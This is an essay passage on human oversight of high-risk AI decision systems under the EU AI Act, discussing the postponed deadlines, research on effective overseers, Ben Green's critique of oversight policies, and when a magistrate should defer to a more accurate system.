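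Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that overseers can understand the systems' capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. A separate article requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

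These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending law took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027, as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include some in courts, hiring and credit scoring. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The Act exempts military systems.

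### Whether people can do what the rules require

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) gives a fuller list of what an effective overseer needs: enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant knowledge, enough self-control to act on it, and intentions that fit the role. A magistrate who spots a bad recommendation but signs it anyway because he is tired lacks self-control, while one who wants to clear the queue quickly lacks the right intentions, even if he is fully informed and alert.

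The conditions help show what each legal rule leaves out. Article 14 mainly covers power and access to knowledge, since those depend on how a company designs its product, but no design can guarantee that the reviewer wants to find errors. The ICO's audit guide on human review goes further by telling organizations to give reviewers manageable caseloads and independence, which should help them stay alert and act on doubts.

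Ben Green doubts that such rules can work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools, because the promise of a human check reassures the public and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its reviewers can do the job, and submit its case to public review before adopting the tool.

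Much of the evidence supports Green, including the bail judges whose overrides made things worse and the testers who approved dangerous commands. But "unable" is too strong as a general claim, since a minority of those judges outperformed their tool and the most experienced radiologists resisted false alarms. Some people can catch errors in some tasks, but you can't identify them by job title. That is a good argument for the testing Green wants, since an agency that has tested its reviewers doesn't have to assume they are competent.

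### When the system is better than any reviewer

No training would help if the system were so much better than people that nobody could tell when to refuse. Suppose there are two options, the magistrate judges 10 percent of cases wrongly, a future system errs in only one case in 1,000, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree in 10,080 of 100,000 cases. A magistrate who overrode the system every time they disagreed would correct 90 errors and introduce 9,990.

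This magistrate does best to defer even when the recommendation looks wrong. A chess grandmaster is in a similar position with a modern chess program, whose strangest moves are usually better than the grandmaster's own. Athey and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently reliable and unbiased AI should hold the right to decide.

The magistrate doesn't seem to author these decisions, even though they have studied the system's record, read the file and drawn the right conclusion about whom to trust. They can't distinguish the system's 100 errors from the thousands of cases in which they are wrong themselves, so they would let all 100 through and don't have an effective veto over individual recommendations. Their judgment supports the policy of deferring, and it would have supported the opposite decision about this defendant just as well if the system had recommended it.

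The magistrate keeps more of the decision if the system is better only at prediction. A patient can't judge a surgeon's estimate that an operation has a 5 percent chance of causing paralysis, but can still decide whether that risk is worth taking to relieve the pain. A magistrate can likewise accept the system's estimate that a defendant has a 40 percent chance of missing court and decide that 40 percent isn't enough to justify jail. The magistrate would then have their own reason to give the defendant, and would refuse any recommendation based on a stricter threshold.

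A defender of the veto could imagine a system that predicts what the magistrate would decide after a week's reflection, and does so more accurately than the magistrate could in an hour. Its decisions would fit the magistrate's standards almost perfectly. This is the hardest case to judge, but a decision that fits someone's standards still seems different from a decision that person made. If a friend who knows your taste orders the meal you would have picked, the friend still chose it, even if you are glad of the choice.

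The magistrate would also need good evidence that the system was this reliable. We can judge a chess program by the games it wins, but a court can't easily check whether it was right to detain someone, and today's pretrial tools make far too many errors to deserve this kind of trust. Unconditional deference will probably be justified sooner in fields such as reading scans, where a biopsy or a later scan often shows which reading was right.
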